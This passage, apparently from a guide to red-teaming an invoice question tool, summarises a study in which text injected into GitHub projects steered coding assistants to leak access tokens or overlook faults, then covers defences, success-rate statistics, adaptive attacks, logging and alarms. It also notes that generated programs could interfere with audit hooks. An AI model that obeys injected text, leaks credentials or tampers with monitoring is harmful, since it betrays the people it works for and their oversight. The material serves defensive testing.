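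|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 | 71.4% (45.4–88.3) | 8 of 55 | 14.5% (7.6–26.2) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 100% (78.5–100) | 0 of 55 | 0% (0–6.5) | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 100% (78.5–100) | 0 of 55 | 0% (0–6.5) | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched real outcomes more often than AgentDojo only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did. The errors came from differences between the simulated and real machines. GitHub's standard step for copying a project's files also saves an access token in a configuration file. A steered assistant could read the token on the real machine, but the simulated shell had no such file and returned nothing. Simulation also predicted thefts that the real sandbox or network rules blocked.

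Even a live test can mislead if the tester has access that an attacker would lack. One attack proposed by a model worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but when the team repeated it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the workflow. For the invoice system, the reviewer should therefore email the test invoice from an outside mailbox so that it passes through the same steps as a supplier's. Pasting it into the database might skip a step that removes the injected text, or one that adds a file name to the prompt.

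Where possible, Isbarov and colleagues judged each attack by checking the state of the repository, such as whether a token appeared in a comment, because injected text can't change that verdict. For attacks meant to make the assistant overlook a fault, they used a model as judge and read every verdict themselves. The question tool is easier to judge because a reviewed script can compute the correct total.

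They also measured how many attacks each defence stopped and whether ordinary review tasks still worked. With no defence, all nine attacks submitted through proposed changes succeeded. A setting that stops GitHub from saving the token reduced this to six, and all five ordinary tasks still worked. Also removing instruction files and shell access reduced it to two, but one ordinary task failed. Finally, limiting automatic review to changes from people on a trusted list stopped the last two attacks, but a second ordinary task failed.

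The study covers only eleven named attacks, so a workflow that resisted them may be open to others. Outside GitHub, the team tested only two attacks on one assistant, on GitLab and Hugging Face. The three benchmarks were not designed for this setting, and a simulator that included the missing files would do better. The providers may also have changed their products since the researchers disclosed the flaws. Finally, with no successes in only five runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 43.4 per cent.

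### How much 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose the reviewer sends the question tool 300 different hostile invoices and none of them changes an answer. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

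If all 300 attempted injections in a test fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean about 100 successes in 10,000 hostile documents. When no attempt succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failed attempts. A single success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

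The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. If the reviewer writes ten invoices and runs each one 30 times, every run of the same invoice may turn out alike, as happened in almost all of the GitInject tests. The reviewer would then learn little more from the 300 runs than from ten, and the bound for ten is 26 per cent. For the same reason, Isbarov and colleagues counted each combination of attack, model and task only once when they calculated the intervals in the table, however often they had run it.

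The bound also assumes that future attacks will resemble the test invoices. An attacker can revise an invoice until it becomes one of the rare texts that succeed, so the average success rate over a fixed set is a poor estimate of that attacker's chances. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

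The reviewer should add a test in which a strong model rewrites the invoice after each failure, and report how many revisions the model was allowed. A ready-made attacker is unlikely to be enough. Kurakin and colleagues found only one attacker, Siren, that others could download and rerun, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models.

The reviewer needs to repeat all the tests in the table when someone changes the company's software or the system beneath it. The reviewer also needs to repeat the injection test, but not the others, when the provider updates the model, even if the company has changed nothing.

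### What to log and when to investigate

The launcher already records the hashes, versions and limits for each run, which is enough to repeat a calculation. To investigate an attack, the company also needs to know who asked each question and what input the model received. For the question tool, the launcher should also record the employee's identity, the full prompt, the model's name and version, the program, every rejected value with the rule it broke, the number of retries, the exit code, and the time and memory used.

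These entries contain supplier text, so the log needs the same care as a program's results. The launcher should write each entry as JSON, the page that displays the entries must encode their text, and no model that writes programs should read the log. Prompts and results may also contain prices and bank details, so only a few people should have access.

Some blocked actions leave no trace by default. In a sandbox without a network, a failed connection returns an error to the program, which can ignore it. The company has to turn on the kernel's audit log to see the attempt. Python offers *audit hooks*, which report calls to functions such as `exec` and `open`, and AgentFuzz uses them to monitor its sinks. The hooks are useful in the launcher, where such calls should follow a familiar pattern. Inside the sandbox, a generated program could interfere with them.

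These events should prompt someone to look:

| Event | What it may mean | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The script's hash differs from the approved one | Someone replaced or edited the script | Stop all runs |
| The totals script tries to open a connection or write outside `/out` | The program or its libraries have changed, since no reviewed line does this | Stop all runs and save the files |
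| A generated program tries the same | The model tried to download a library, or someone steered it | Withhold the answer and read the program |
| A dummy password or nonsense word turns up in a prompt, a result or outgoing traffic | Data crossed a boundary that should have held | Find the route before the next run |
| A program singles out a supplier that the question did not mention | Supplier text may have reached the model | Compare the program with the question |
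| The question tool and the totals script give different totals for the same month | The program left something out or counted it twice | Recompute the answer with a reviewed script |
| One supplier accounts for most rejected values or failed programs | A changed invoice layout, or someone testing the system | Read that supplier's recent invoices |
| Retries or model costs rise suddenly | A fault, or text designed to waste money | Lower the retry limit |

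The first two events should never happen in normal use, so one occurrence is enough to stop the system. The others have innocent explanations, and people will soon ignore an alarm that goes off every day. The company should run the system for a few weeks and set the thresholds based on how often each of these events occurs. It should also name the person who receives the alarms and can switch off the question tool.

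When an alarm points to a particular invoice, the archived prompts and input files show which other runs included it. The investigator can then remove the invoice from the prompt, leave it in the data file, and ask the model for a new program. In the September example, the new total would be higher by exactly the amount supplier 118 billed. Since a model may write different programs for the same question, the investigator should repeat this several times with and without the invoice before concluding that the invoice caused the difference.
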